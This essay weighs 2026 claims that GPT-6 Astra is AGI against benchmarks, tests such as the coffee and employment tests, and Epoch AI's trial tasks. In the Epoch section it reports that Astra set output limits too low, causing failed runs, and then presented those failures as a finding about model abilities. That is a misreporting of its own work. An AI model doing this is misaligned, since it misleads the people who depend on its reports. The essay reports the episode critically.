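Keeping questions private no longer guarantees that a test is new to a model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The private puzzles would then resemble ones the model had trained on, even though it had never seen them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of numbers, correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

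To make this harder, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones and checked pairs of games for overlap. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with no more than half the code of two separate programs. But developers know the format and the list of core knowledge, so they can still train models on similar games. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from this kind of preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't be sure how much a model was trained on similar games.

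The foundation's main answer is to keep making new tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. A completely new format tests novelty the first time a model is tested on it. The launch scores are therefore the cleanest evidence about the models of March 2026, because developers had not had months to prepare them, although the standard setup may have held them back. Later scores reflect both learning ability and preparation, in unknown proportions. This approach also makes the threshold for AGI depend on the test designers, since the gap between humans and AI could seem to close only because the designers had run out of ideas.

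Chollet suggested another method in 2019. A tester could take an AI trained on one game, such as Dota 2, give it related games that its developers had not known about, and measure how much practice it needed to reach a set level in each. Developers could prepare for this too, by training on hundreds of different games, but Chollet's formula would treat that training as prior knowledge and lower the system's score. Someone who needs a machine for unforeseen work would have less reason to object to such training, provided the work really was unlike anything in it.

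## One system against many definitions: the AGI claims about GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, but two prominent executives made stronger claims. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

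### What Brockman and Huang meant

Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He didn't apply the definition in OpenAI's charter.

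Brockman's nearest thing to a criterion was that the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its internal settings or by writing notes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a workaround for missing memory, so they and Brockman could disagree about whether a model that recalls a user's address has learned anything.

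In his post, Huang congratulated OpenAI and credited Nvidia's hardware. According to Free Press Journal (2026), he wrote that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. He had a commercial interest in the claim, although that doesn't make it false. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

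Huang had made a more testable claim in March. Fortune (2026) reports that when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, Huang said that AGI was already here. That is a strange definition, but people could check whether an AI has built such a company. TechSpot reports that Huang later called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a standard by which the chess computer Deep Blue would also count as AGI for chess.

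Marcus replied to the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing tests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, which it published on 10 September 2026, compares Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed. The table shows some of these tests.

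| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence about Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn small games without instructions | Direct: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | Direct: 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks using ordinary computer software | Direct: 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions, with tools | Direct: 57.2% |
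| Imitation game | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't account for | Earlier GPT models only |

The direct evidence covers reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This is a wide range, but a person could do all of it at a desk. The society says nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

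In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in an imitation game took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Astra is far more capable, so it could probably do as well. But developers also change how their models talk, and a model that always admits to being an AI would lose the game however intelligent it was.

The direct scores also can't be averaged into a measure of generality, because each test has its own scale. Astra's 57.2% on very hard academic questions may be more impressive than its 72.6% on computer tasks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

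### Coffee, jobs and ten tasks

Several older proposals are much less like exams. The coffee test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A machine has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to make a cup with whatever coffee maker is there. Astra would need a robot body to attempt it. The test is a poor definition of general intelligence, because a robot that could only make coffee, in any house, would pass and a paralysed physicist would fail. It is still a good check on whether a machine can cope with an ordinary home.

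The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction it can do acceptably measures progress. This test covers far more than making coffee and gives partial credit, but the fraction depends on whether "job" means an occupation or one worker's position. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, one of which employs 91 of its 100 workers. A machine that can do only that occupation scores 10% if we count occupations and 91% if we count positions.

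Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers.
2. Answer questions about the characters and plot of a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
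5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks involve a prize-winning achievement, so a system that succeeds on eight must do at least one thing that hardly any human can. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and points out that Marcus also helped develop the AGI Score. That score uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and most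 well-educated adults would fail the ten-task test badly.

The complaint is fair if the ten tasks are meant to define AGI, but weaker if they are only meant as evidence of it, because passing a test can be convincing even if most general minds would fail it. Failing the ten tasks would then be only weak evidence that a system was not AGI.

### One model or several

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model, more capable than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Astra converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society uses this to distinguish what Astra can do from what OpenAI's models can do together.

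The distinction would affect Astra's score on the ten tasks. Astra's contribution is an example of the tenth task, though one proof doesn't show that it could convert any proof it was given. The discovery might count towards the ninth, but the other model made it.

Pooling results from several models can make a group of specialists look general. Suppose a company has ten models, each of which gets full marks on a different one of ten abilities and zero on the rest. The company's best results add up to 100%, but each model scores 10%. If the company sells a product that sends every request to the right model, it's fair to test that product as a whole, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. But some tasks, like the plan to wake a Go opponent with a phone call, need several abilities at once, so the ten specialists would also have to share their knowledge.

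### The argument that AGI was already here

In February, seven months before Astra, four researchers argued in Nature that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Unlike Huang, they started from a definition: a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

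An account by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is what Turing's test requires, including basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that the third couldn't be necessary because few humans reach it. They also said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Since no person is perfect or has mastered every subject, Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

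This is a useful correction to tests that most people would fail. But people and models tend to have different gaps. A person who can't do organic chemistry has usually never studied it, and could learn some. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but could hardly store new memories. A month after the Nature article, the best models still failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games. Whether such gaps matter depends on how much "almost all" leaves out, and Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

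*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes Chen and colleagues' replies to several objections, and philosophers and other readers dispute those replies in the comments. One objection is that a mind needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The commenter Daniel Story answers that such an alien might be intelligent but still not meet their definition, which covers almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, including some that involve controlling movement. Another commenter, Will Conner, adds that Hawking had a body and acted in the world through it. He thinks the serious form of the objection is that a general intelligence has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings.

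The Hawking example shows that someone can remain intelligent after losing most of their ability to move. It is weaker evidence that a mind could develop without ever moving or sensing anything, because Hawking learned about the world as a healthy child.

Another objection is that models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. They conclude that slow learning doesn't imply less intelligence. But the example shows only that the two are equally good at chess. If both took up Go tomorrow, most people would expect the faster learner to do better, and Chollet would call that player more intelligent. The example is convincing only to someone who already defines intelligence by what a system can do now.

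The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, since a table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a conversation without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table. Covering every 100-character message from a 30-character keyboard would take about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that size doesn't matter in principle, and he's right that good answers don't logically prove intelligence. But because a real machine has no room for the table, good answers to enough new questions are evidence that it is doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system of feasible size can give good answers, but that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

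*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers their question a bigger problem than their answer. The shift matters because many people now expect AGI to have more than broad abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people use the term to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

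### Is language enough?

Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which he considers general although they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but doing that well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Users can ask the model for an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

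Musser replies that this isn't true of humans. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. If language and thought are separate in people, fluent language is weak evidence of other mental abilities. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and thought are not so cleanly separated in language models.

The patients show that people can think without language, but they don't show whether a language model can have language without much thought. Tests of other abilities are more informative. The language models of 2024, for example, wrote fluently but did far worse than children in the Animal-AI arena. Learning to talk may be a good way to acquire many abilities, but a tester still has to check which ones a system has acquired.

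Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems fail for a different reason. He says a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and still learn and reason better. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Huang's announcement was premature by Bach's definition, although by Agüera y Arcas's, AGI had already existed for several years.

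### Trial days at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Astra on something closer to Nilsson's employment test. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

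The researchers graded the results against the criteria they would use for an employee's work, where 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. If a task has 20 criteria, a score of 65% leaves seven unmet, which someone has to find and fix. The unmet criteria may also be the hardest, so the models weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job.

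One of Astra's mistakes was a failure of judgment. It designed an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required this kind of judgment.

A second round in November tested later models, so its results aren't evidence about the version of Astra that Huang and Brockman were discussing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark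 results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results are good evidence that strong benchmark scores don't guarantee finished work, but they come from a few tasks at one unusual employer. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, which is sensible for tracking what AI still can't do but makes failure on the remaining tasks more likely. Employees' scores under the same rules would be a useful comparison, since a new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask might miss some criteria too.

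GPT-6 Astra is therefore AGI by Agüera y Arcas's definition, not yet a satisfactory employee by Epoch's, and unable to attempt the coffee test without a robot. All three verdicts can be right, so anyone who says AGI has arrived has to say which test they mean. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, did so in November. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He notes that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. Unlike Huang's post, this gives critics a way to test the claim, by looking for computer tasks on which Fable 5.2 falls short of most experts, or to reject the definition because it leaves out so much.
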